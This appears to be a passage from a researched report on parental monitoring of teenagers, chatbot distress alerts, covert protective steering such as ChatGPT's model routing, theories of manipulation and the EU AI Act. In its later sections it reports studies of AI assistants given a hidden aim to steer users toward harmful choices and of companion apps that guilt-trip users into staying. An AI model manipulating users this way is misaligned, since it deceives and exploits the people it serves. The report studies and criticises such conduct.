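The psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr distinguished what parents know about their teenagers from how much they monitor them in *Parental Monitoring* (2000). They surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden, along with their parents, about three ways a parent might learn what a teenager is doing. The teenager could tell them (disclosure), the parent could ask the teenager or the teenager's friends (solicitation), or the parent could have rules that require the teenager to explain where they are going (control). Disclosure accounted for most of what parents knew and was the most closely linked to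 less rule-breaking and less contact with the police. A Swedish article on the research used the conclusion as its title, *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001).

Later studies mostly found the same. *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (Liu, Chen and Brown, 2019) combined 32 of them. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, teenagers' disclosure correlated with parents' knowledge at 0.52, compared with 0.42 for parental warmth, 0.38 for rules and 0.34 for asking. In studies that followed families over time, the figure for asking was only 0.20. Warmth and rules together accounted for almost half of the differences in how much teenagers disclosed, which suggests that parents can influence over the years what their teenagers choose to tell them.

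According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall's *A Historical Overview of the Field*, only one question in Stattin and Kerr's measure dealt with whether teenagers were willing to disclose. Some of the "disclosure" it recorded may therefore have been answers to parents' questions. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control as Predictors*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) followed 1,215 teenagers in eight countries from age 13 to 16. Parents' questions did not predict later disclosure on the full scale, but they did when the researchers left out the items about keeping secrets. Teenagers who felt overcontrolled went on to disclose less. So a parent who asks about a teenager's day may well hear more, as long as the questions don't feel like control.

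### Does monitoring change what teenagers do?

A single survey can't show whether teenagers who are open with their parents stay out of trouble or whether teenagers in trouble stop talking to them. Pinquart and Reeg (2025), in *Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents*, tried to separate the two by combining 571 studies of about two million young people, of which 172 followed participants over time, for almost three years on average. A negative figure in the table means that more of the behaviour goes with less use of alcohol, tobacco or other drugs.

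| What the studies measured | Correlation with substance use at the time | Correlation with later change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager's disclosure | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Parents' knowledge | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Rules and similar control | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Asking and checking | −0.12 | −0.02 (could be zero) |

These effects are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is under 4% for the largest figure in the table and under 1% for any of the later changes. Teenagers' drug and alcohol use also seems to affect how much their parents monitor them. Parents of teenagers who used more at the start monitored slightly less later on, perhaps because the parents gave up on rules or the teenagers stopped telling them things.

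Pinquart and Reeg recommend that parents encourage disclosure rather than ask for information. Their figures don't fully support favoring one over the other, because few of the long-term estimates cover either approach and the margins of error overlap.

Their category of asking and checking includes looking at a teenager's social media posts and questioning friends. A chatbot's distress alert is probably closest to this, since the parent learns something from a source other than the teenager. The fit is loose because a parent checking what a teenager did on Saturday night is looking for misbehaviour, while the alert means a teenager may need help.

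Most of these studies compare one family with another, and strict families may differ from lenient ones in income, neighbourhood or the child's temperament. Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, compared each family with itself instead. They surveyed 1,515 Swedish teenagers up to three times, starting at about 13. In simplified form, their model is:

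$$d_{i,t+1} - \bar{d}_i = \beta\,(r_{i,t} - \bar{r}_i) + \text{other terms}$$

Here *r* is how strict the rules were in family *i* in year *t*, *d* is the teenager's delinquency, and the bars mark that family's averages. A negative β means that a year of stricter rules than usual tends to be followed by a year of less delinquency than usual. Kapetanovic and colleagues found this pattern, although an earlier study of the same kind did not. They also found that parents' questions and teenagers' disclosure reinforced each other. The method controls for lasting differences between families, but not for events, such as a divorce, that change both the rules and the teenager's behaviour.

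The rules in this study were ones like "ask before you stay out late on a weekday". A teenager knows about such a rule, and her parents can enforce it without reading her messages.

Monitoring seldom seems to make drug use worse. *Do Parental Communication and Monitoring Counteract Substance Use* (2026), a review, found either a protective link or none. But monitoring can harm teenagers in other ways. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a Swedish study in which rules predicted less rule-breaking but also lower self-esteem. Teenagers whose parents were more restrictive felt more overcontrolled, and that feeling predicted more symptoms of depression. For parents worried about suicide, the link to depression matters more than a small fall in drinking.

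Studies disagree about which teenagers benefit from their parents' questions. In American research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite, mothers' questions were associated with falling delinquency among teenagers who had a lot of unsupervised time or who doubted their parents' authority. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* reports that questions can make things worse for teenagers who get on badly with their parents.

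### What teenagers made of safety apps

The first apps for protecting teenagers on smartphones gave parents most of the control. In *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, Wisniewski and colleagues (2017) examined 75 Android apps and found that 89% of the apps' features served parental control, mainly by monitoring or restricting the teenager. The other 11% helped teenagers manage risks themselves, for example by noticing a problem or asking for help.

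For *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) analysed 736 Google Play reviews of 37 such apps, all written by children aged 8 to 19. Of the reviews, 76% gave one star. Children complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationships with their parents. The true share of unhappy children is probably lower, because contented children have little reason to review an app their parents chose.

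In *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, also from 2018, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers. Teenagers whose parents used control apps reported more online risks, such as harassment and unwanted sexual content, than other teenagers. The apps may have failed to protect them, or parents may have installed the apps because something had already gone wrong.

All this research predates AI companions. The apps it studied typically blocked websites or listed messages, so parents saw much that had nothing to do with danger. An alert limited to suicide would reveal far less, and teenagers might accept it more easily.

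### Parents and experts read AI chats

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), Yu, Cao and colleagues showed excerpts from real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Both groups explained what seemed risky and who should hear about it. The excerpts came from 253 chat logs that 11 users aged 13 to 21 had donated.

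The parents sometimes called a conversation high risk after a single mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange, while the experts paid more attention to whether a theme came back or grew stronger. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing roleplay as well as crises. One wanted to know "even if it's the most minor conversation". The experts would mostly tell parents only about suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and would offer the teenager a helpline or a professional in milder cases. One suggested answering a passing remark with a hotline number and telling parents if the remarks formed a pattern.

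Yu and colleagues counted parents who were also experts as experts, so the disagreement isn't simply between people with and without children. Training may make someone more aware of what can go wrong after a disclosure, but it may also make them underestimate how it feels to find out too late. The main study had only 21 participants, four of whom completed just part of it, so it is a good source of arguments but doesn't reliably show how common each view is.

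The two groups largely agreed on what an alert should contain. They wanted some context and advice on how to start a conversation, but not raw transcripts. The context would have helped Lena's father. He would have known what to ask if the alert had included even a sentence about the possibility that the worrying lines were fiction.

Yu and colleagues interviewed no teenagers about alerts, which is a serious gap because much of the argument is about how teenagers would react. Earlier research they cite suggests teenagers would set different limits. In it, parents thought none of a teenager's digital possessions should be off limits, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages.

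### Acting in time or going quiet

The best argument for telling a parent is that a parent can do things a chatbot can't, such as sitting with the teenager, removing a dangerous object from the house or calling a doctor. *Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior* lists nine ways monitoring could reduce misbehaviour. Some of these, such as strengthening the teenager's relationship with the parent, would also apply to a teenager in distress. The Vancouver counsellor's remark that families often don't know their child is struggling somewhat supports this argument. Such cases show that an alert can tell a parent something new, but not how often this leads to useful help.

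There is better evidence that teenagers behave differently when they expect a parent to find out. HealthDay's *A Parent's Watchful Eye Does Keep Kids From Drugs, Alcohol* (2024) covers a study of younger teenagers who were not heavy users. The researchers estimated that substance use would have been 40% higher if the thought of their parents finding out had not held some of them back. That caution prevents harm when it keeps a teenager from drinking, but it could also keep a suicidal teenager from telling anyone, and she would still be suicidal without anyone knowing.

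The most relevant evidence on whether teenagers confide less in parents who intrude comes from *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2012), which followed 497 Dutch teenagers and their parents for three years. When teenagers felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the teenagers' greater secrecy explained part of the link. The study looked at intrusions by parents themselves, so a rare alert from an AI that the teenager knows about in advance might not have the same effect.

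Teenagers can also switch to another service. One expert in the study by Yu and colleagues thought that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents. There seems to be no count of how many have switched for this reason, but switching would be easy. A teenager can even stay on ChatGPT and use an adult's date of birth to open an account that isn't linked to a parent's, which OpenAI's age estimates may not catch.

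Suppose 100 teenagers in crisis would each confide in a chatbot, and its monitor catches 80% of the cases it sees. If alerts put nobody off, 80 parents hear. If 30 of the teenagers stop confiding, 56 parents hear, and 30 teenagers lose whatever help the chatbot gave them. Let *s* be the share who stop, *b* the average benefit of telling a parent about a real case, and *c* the average cost when a teenager stops confiding. Leaving false alerts aside, the alerts do more good than harm if:

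$$0.8\,(1 - s)\,b > s\,c$$

If telling a parent helps as much as silence hurts, alerts are worthwhile until about 44% of the teenagers go quiet. If it helps only a quarter as much, they are worthwhile until about 17% do. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Silence could do almost no harm if the chatbot handles crises badly, as the lawsuits allege, and great harm if the teenager moves to a companion app with no safeguards.

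### Apple's dropped notification

In August 2021, Apple announced a feature for children's accounts in its Messages app. If a child received a sexually explicit photo, software on the phone would blur it and display a warning. If the child was 12 or younger and the parents had turned on notifications, the software would also warn the child that the parents would get a message if the child viewed the photo. A similar warning would appear before the child sent a sexually explicit photo.

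More than 90 civil society groups objected in an open letter that CDT organised. They argued that Apple was assuming the adult on the account was a parent with a healthy relationship with the child. In a hostile home, a notification could put a child in danger, and the groups were especially worried about LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents. When the feature reached iPhones that December, Apple had removed the notification. The phone still blurred the photo, warned the child and offered a way to message a trusted adult.

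Apple's decision not to alert parents protected children from dangerous parents, but it also removed a safeguard for children with kind ones. If an adult who is grooming a ten-year-old sends her a sexual photo, she may open it and tell nobody, and her parents will get no alert.

Under the original plan, a child could prevent the notification by leaving the photo unopened. A distress monitor can't offer that choice, because it flags a message only after the teenager has written it. A fair warning would have to come either before she starts confiding or after the message is flagged but before the alert is sent.

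### Designs between full access and none

No study seems to have compared the main designs with each other, so the advantages and drawbacks in this table are partly inference.

| Design | What the adult learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Every message | The parent can see the context | Teenagers have the most reason to hide or leave |
| Weekly summary | Topics and patterns | Shows a slow decline | Reveals private matters that pose no danger |
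| Topic alerts | That a chosen topic came up | Families can set their own limits | Many alerts about ordinary curiosity |
| Crisis-only alerts | That there may be serious danger | Intrudes rarely | Comes late in a slow decline |
| Alerts the teenager sees first | The same, after she has had a chance to respond | Corrects mistakes | Costs time, and she may hide a real crisis |
| Recipient the teenager chooses | The same, but another adult may learn it | She is more likely to trust the person | She may choose nobody, or someone who can't help |
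| No outside alerts | Nothing | Protects privacy best | Relies on her to seek help |

Some parents in the study by Yu and colleagues liked summaries, which also suit the experts' interest in patterns. But a fair summary of a teenager's week might mention a crush or a question about her sexuality. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall report that teenagers resist monitoring most when it concerns matters they consider personal. A summary limited to signs of danger would avoid much of this problem, but it would be close to a crisis alert.

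The parents wanted topic alerts to come with concrete examples of what each setting allowed, because they wouldn't know what a label such as "Level 2" meant. A family could allow conversations about dating but ask to be alerted to ones about drugs. The operator would still have to distinguish a teenager who is planning to take a drug from one who is writing an essay about it.

Showing the teenager an alert first could give her half an hour to explain, tell her parent herself or ask for a different adult. If she didn't respond, the alert would go out, and in an immediate emergency the operator could skip the wait. In the invented school example, 16 of 65 alerts were real. If the students cleared up 40 of the 49 false alerts but also got 4 real ones withdrawn, adults would receive 21 alerts, of which 12 were real. The share of real alerts would rise from 25% to 57%, but adults would miss four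 more crises. A reviewer could reduce that number by refusing to withdraw an alert when the original messages were explicit.

This design also lets the parent hear the news from the teenager, which is how parents in the older research learned most of what they knew. But the teenager may not gain all the benefits associated with disclosure in those studies, because telling a parent to meet a deadline is different from wanting to tell them.

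Even letting a teenager pick which parent gets the alert could help, since research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite found that some teenagers tell one parent things they don't tell the other. Letting her pick a brother or sister is riskier. In one American study, boys who confided in their sisters had fewer symptoms of depression, but girls whose brothers confided in them had more. An aunt or a teacher would be a safer choice, and a helpline could be the fallback if that person doesn't answer.

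The design should also depend on the teenager's age. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* combined 31 studies that followed teenagers over time, and found that parental control and teenagers' disclosure normally decline while secrecy grows. A 16-year-old who becomes more private is therefore usually developing normally. The monitor could allow for this by making parents the default recipients at 13 and letting the teenager name another adult by 16 or 17.

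## When does protective steering become covert influence?

A teenager usually learns of an alert eventually, but she may never notice steering. When Lena's chatbot became gentler, nothing on her screen explained why. She can't be grateful for the change or object to it unless she knows that the software adjusted itself to a guess about her mood.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Persuasion openly offers arguments or incentives. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, but she knows what is happening to her. A manipulator interferes with her decision-making without her knowing. The paper lists three marks of a manipulative practice, of which only the first is strictly necessary: it is hidden, it exploits a weakness in how people decide, and it targets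 particular people.

Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation even when it is well meant. In one of their examples, your friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight. Before an evening out, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. You agree that this was the better choice, but your friends still manipulated you because they hid what they were doing. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation may sometimes be justified, for instance to stop a kidnapping, but they still count it as a harm to be weighed against the benefit.

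A distress monitor can easily have the first and third marks, since it acts on one user's inferred mood and can do so without telling her. Whether it has the second depends on what it does. Deleting a cruel sentence protects a vulnerable user, but using her loneliness to keep her online exploits her.

The account doesn't require a company to explain everything. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can tell who put it there and roughly why, so the influence is open even if they don't know how it works psychologically. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's operator doesn't have to publish its classifier, but users should be able to tell that the software responds to their mood, and for whose benefit.

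Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. For example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt even though she can see exactly what he is doing. Klenk considers influence manipulative when someone wants another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons for it. He calls this careless influence. It isn't always wrong, and he suspects that parents may often use it on young children.

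Susser and colleagues don't count open guilt trips as manipulation. In their view, a father who openly guilt-trips his daughter has coerced her if she can't resist, and has persuaded her with bad reasons if she can. Klenk replies that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. Whether a company's conduct counts as manipulation would then depend on how alert its users are, and policymakers could too easily settle for educating the public. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging a company's practices, including whether it tried to conceal its influence, rather than whether each attempt worked.

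Klenk also proposes a question for app designers: would they have chosen the same notification if it gave users no reason to act? If they would, because it brings people back to the app anyway, the notification is manipulative. (The paper prints "no" as the incriminating answer, but its own definition requires "yes".)

### Advice that only the character receives

Unless the operator discloses it, EmoGuard's advice to a chatbot character is hidden and targeted. A user may assume that the character's words come from its personality and her own messages, and have no reason to suspect a third party.

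On Klenk's account, the content of the advice matters more. A character that asks a user whether she has talked to her sister gives her something to think about, while one that changes the subject to something cheerful may improve her mood without showing her any reason to feel better. Qiu and colleagues' system learns from conversations in which a depression score rose, so it could count either approach as a success.

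EmoGuard changes what a user reads because of an estimate of her emotional state. An operator might object that ordinary training also builds the company's choices into every reply, and nobody expects a notice about that, but training applies to all users. A line on the character's profile, such as "A safety system may adjust this character's replies if you seem upset", would tell her about the changes without interrupting the fiction.

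### ChatGPT changes model mid-conversation

OpenAI announced its model switching in a post on 2 September 2025, not in the chat. In the same post, which introduced parental alerts, it said it would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer on its answers, whichever model the user had selected.

Users were already sensitive about this. In August, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, a model many of them found warm, and restored it after protests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised that ChatGPT would display which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

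In late September, after subscribers complained about odd replies, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing "a new safety routing system". He said that the system switched models temporarily, message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (reposted in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder observed, covers far more than acute distress. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that the model could change without the user noticing.

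Subscribers objected to both the secrecy and the loss of control. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". The #keep4o community, which campaigned for GPT-4o, condemned rerouting "without notice or consent". *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that an imaginary scenario about company politics set off the switch, and asks for a way to opt out. It also reports that the user was stuck on the other model, which doesn't fit Turley's description and may have been a bug.

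These complaints don't show how most users felt, because people who were strongly attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to complain. Some of them may have been the people OpenAI was worried about. But that attachment also makes an unexplained switch risky, since someone who relies on a familiar model when distressed may suddenly get a different one. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that losing a familiar model can be upsetting, especially for people who used it to get through stressful moments.

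OpenAI kept routing sensitive messages but changed the model that received them. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that those sent to a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which could help more quickly. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* reports that the company again said ChatGPT would identify the active model.

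Telling users about a model switch only when they ask is a weak form of notice, because a user has to suspect a switch before she asks. The system also routes each message separately, so her question could go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply she is asking about.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This also ended distress routing for them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI explained the change by saying its new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, had better safety scores. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record a move to GPT-6 models in October. The entries from late September through the end of October do not mention safety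 routing. It is unclear whether any distressed messages still go to a different model.

The steering has continued, and more of it now happens inside the model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that retraining the default model had reduced unsatisfactory responses to distress by 65–80%. When the same model handles both homework and despair, users who ask for its name don't learn whether it is steering them.

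In May 2026, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as rare, temporary and limited to serious risks. On the then-default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

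The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but leaves room for mistakes. OpenAI doesn't mention telling users that a summary exists or letting them correct it. If a summary recorded Lena's monologue as a real crisis, ChatGPT might give a guarded answer to her biology homework question a week later, and she wouldn't know why.

### The Facebook experiment

More than a decade earlier, Facebook had tested whether changing what people see changes how they feel. For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the News Feeds of 689,003 randomly chosen users for a week in January 2012. Facebook hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance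 of being hidden at a given viewing. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call small, and it was detectable only because the sample was enormous.

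Word counts are also a rough measure of feeling. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any worse. The researchers replied that tiny effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, which is true, but the effect on each person is still tiny.

The public reaction was mostly about consent. The researchers relied on Facebook's data use policy, which users had accepted on joining, and nobody told the participants that they were in an experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of an opt-out. Susser and colleagues judge the practice by whether it is concealed, not by how well it works, so by their account the tiny effect is no defence.

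### Chatbots that push

A chatbot writes to one person and adapts to each answer, so it can do more than rearrange other people's posts. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss invented dilemmas with an AI assistant. Some were about money, such as what to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. One assistant was neutral, another had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

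| Assistant | Moved towards the harmful option, financial | Moved towards the harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These effects are far larger than Facebook's, though people may be more careful when the money or the friendship is real. The aim alone was enough to produce them, and adding the tactics made no measurable difference. An auditor who searched a chatbot's instructions for a list of forbidden tactics could therefore miss the problem.

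In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 user farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps often replied with guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or language about keeping the user from leaving. Rates varied widely, and the wellness app Flourish never replied this way, so such replies are avoidable.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally do little after saying goodbye. Those who stayed were driven by curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Participants also saw the replies as manipulative and expressed more interest in leaving the app for good.

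The pressure in a reply such as "You're leaving already?" is visible, so the reply fits Klenk's account better. The user can notice it and still give in. Disclosure alone won't solve this, since a company could announce that its AI companion gets sad at goodbyes and still benefit when users stay longer.

### When the protector profits from attention

A monitor that detects a user's loneliness late at night could prompt a chatbot to suggest calling a friend, or to become better company. Both responses look caring, but the second also keeps the user on the app, which benefits a company that sells subscriptions or advertising, or that reports active user numbers to investors.

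Kramer described mixed motives of this kind after the Facebook experiment became public. He wrote that the team wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, but also worried that friends' negativity might make people avoid Facebook. OpenAI may also have had mixed motives when it ended automatic switching for most users. The company cited safety scores, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the router had hurt the number of daily users, a key measure for OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

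Protective steering can go wrong without anyone intending harm. Suppose a team tests two gentle replies on distressed users. After the first, 30 in 100 users contact a friend, and the average chat ends within four minutes. After the second, 20 in 100 do, and the average chat lasts fifteen minutes. If the team measures only chat length and complaints, it will choose the second. Susser and colleagues might not call this manipulation, because they require an intention to hide the influence. Klenk's account would count it as manipulation, because the team didn't care whether the reply showed users a reason to act.

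An operator can reduce the conflict by withholding engagement figures from the people who design safety replies, and by counting it as a success when a user logs off to talk to someone.

### Would telling the user do harm?

Telling a user that the AI has changed how it talks to her because she seems distressed could embarrass her or make her feel watched, and she might stop confiding in it. Some people therefore think it is kinder to say nothing, and a good therapist doesn't announce each change of tone. But a therapist's patient knows she is talking to a therapist and expects him to respond to her mood. Someone chatting to a fictional demon or getting help with an essay wouldn't expect that unless the operator gave them reason to.

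A notice can avoid much of the shame by describing the software rather than the user's state of mind. The warnings that Ben-Zion and colleagues designed for SHIELD describe the companion's behaviour, and a label could say "A more careful model wrote this reply." OpenAI already gives adults a much more alarming warning before it considers notifying a trusted contact.

The other worry is that steering stops working once people know about it. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with defaults. Participants filled in a hypothetical document about their end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected. The researchers told some of them about the default beforehand, and others afterwards with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. A preselected box is different from a conversation with someone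 in despair, so the claim that notice spoils the effect is a guess until OpenAI or another operator tests notices on its own product.

There is a good exception for emergencies. If a user is in immediate danger, the chatbot should deal with that first and explain later.

### Before, during or after

| When the user is told | What she can do about it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, for example at sign-up | Choose a setting or another product while calm | She may forget, and can't tell when it happens |
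| At the moment, for example by a label | Correct a mistake or ask for the usual model | May embarrass her or interrupt a crisis |
| Afterwards, for example in a log | Look at it calmly, complain, correct the record | Too late to change that conversation |

OpenAI gave advance notice in a blog post on 2 September, but only to people who read company blogs. A sentence shown once in the app would have reached far more users.

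The right combination of notice, logs, and labels depends on how much the steering changes. For a softer tone, advance notice and a log are probably enough, because labeling every gentle sentence would be absurd. If the system switches to another model, the reply should carry a label, especially if the user pays to choose the model. If it writes a summary that affects later chats, the user should be able to read and challenge it, as Lena would need to.

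A log would be as useful to a controlling partner as a mood report. ChatGPT has let users lock individual chats behind a PIN since October 2026, and a log could have the same protection, but a partner can demand the PIN. Users should be able to delete the log or choose not to keep one.

### A test for designers

A designer can ask two questions about any protective steering. Would the user endorse it on learning of it? And can she find out?

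The first needs evidence, because designers tend to assume that people will be grateful. A few days after an intervention, an operator could show volunteers the reply they received next to the one they would otherwise have seen. It should ask what they think of the method as well as the outcome. In the martini example, you might be glad you stayed sober and still be annoyed with your friends. If 90 of 100 volunteers approve, the other 10 are a reason to offer an opt-out, particularly since people who felt betrayed may have left before being asked.

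Both answers have to be yes. Users can easily notice an AI companion guilt-tripping them when they say goodbye, but few would endorse it. Many might approve of the advice from an undisclosed EmoGuard, but they can't find out about it. ChatGPT's model switching in September 2025 did poorly on the second question, and whether users would endorse it probably depended on what triggered the switch. Someone who had written about suicide might well accept a more careful model, but someone who had written about office politics did not.

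Lena would probably endorse the gentler replies she got that night. She might feel differently about a summary, based on a monologue for her drama class, that made the chatbot treat her warily for weeks.

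## What does the law require, and whom does it put in charge?

How much an operator must tell Lena depends on where she lives, how old she is, and whether its software reads her words or her voice. The European Union regulates software that infers emotions, most strictly when it works from a face, a voice or a body. California regulates chatbots, and in 2027 will begin enforcing detailed rules on what they must do for children in distress. In much of the rest of the United States, the main safeguard is general consumer law.

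### Europe's ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the ban protects workers but not customers, so a call centre may analyse its callers' moods but not its staff's. Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that prompts a tired pilot to take a break.

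Each member state's market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the rules, enforces the ban. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's guidelines read the safety exception narrowly. Under them, general stress monitoring does not count as a safety purpose, and software meant to detect burnout or depression at work or in education is banned. On that reading, an employer can't make a mood-reading webcam lawful by calling it a wellbeing tool. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, so a court could read the exception more broadly.

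### Why a monitor that reads only text may escape

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data (Bird & Bird, *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*). Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). Lena's two lines describe how she feels, but they aren't measurements of her body or behaviour.

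The ban covers AI systems that infer emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines add the biometric condition, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists inference from written text among the practices the guidelines leave outside the ban. The Commission can cite the Act's preamble, which justifies the ban by the dangers of inferring emotions from biometric data. But lawmakers defined a term and then didn't use it in the ban, so they may have meant the ban to be wider.

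The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of official examples, helps to show where the line falls for different signals.

| What the software analyses | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| The words someone types | No, on the Commission's reading |
| The rhythm of the typing | Probably, since the Commission treats keystroke patterns as biometric |
| A caller's tone of voice | Yes |
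| Heart rate or voice, measured by a watch to track mood | Yes, even if only the wearer sees the result |
| A driver's closing eyes | No, because drowsiness is a physical state |

If Lena had spoken to her chatbot, a monitor that analysed her tone would have counted as an emotion recognition system. A monitor that used only a transcript probably would not have, although it could have produced the same score.

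The Act is therefore strictest about signals such as facial expressions, which are often poor guides to what someone feels, and least strict about words, which can reveal much more. This makes some sense, because cameras can record the facial expressions of people who never agreed to share anything, and nobody chooses their heart rate. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot at night didn't choose to be monitored either.

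### The high-risk rules and their new dates

Outside work and education, the Act allows systems that read emotions from biometric data but classes them as "high-risk", which means they need special controls. The maker of a mood-tracking watch, for example, will have to manage known risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It may also need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses products before they go on sale, unless it follows official technical standards in full.

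The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, so a company has a reason to launch its watch in November 2027 and avoid significant design changes after that. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their designs change.

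A text-only distress monitor would not count as high-risk under the emotion recognition category, and no other category on the high-risk list clearly covers it. The list includes AI that classifies emergency calls, but Lena hadn't called anyone.

The same regulation strengthens the AI Office, a part of the Commission that supervises products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the service built on it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the main changes. The office can fine companies that break the Act and impose daily penalties on those that refuse an inspection or withhold information. It must publish its decisions. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them if necessary.

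### Manipulation and the duty to inform

According to Modulos' *The EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, two clauses of the AI Act ban manipulative, deceptive or exploitative uses of AI, but only when they "materially distort" behaviour and lead to significant harm. One of the clauses applies specifically to people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

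Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation even when it is kind, but the Act would leave most protective steering alone because a gentler reply rarely causes significant harm. Companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye come closer to violating it. A regulator would still have to show that keeping users on the app longer caused significant harm or was likely to, which is hard when each user loses only a little time.

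Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally to inform the people exposed to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July amendments left these duties largely in place. But the emotion recognition duty depends on the same biometric definition. Under the Act, Lena's operator would have to tell her that she was talking to a machine, but not that it was scoring her for distress.

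### European data protection law covers the words too

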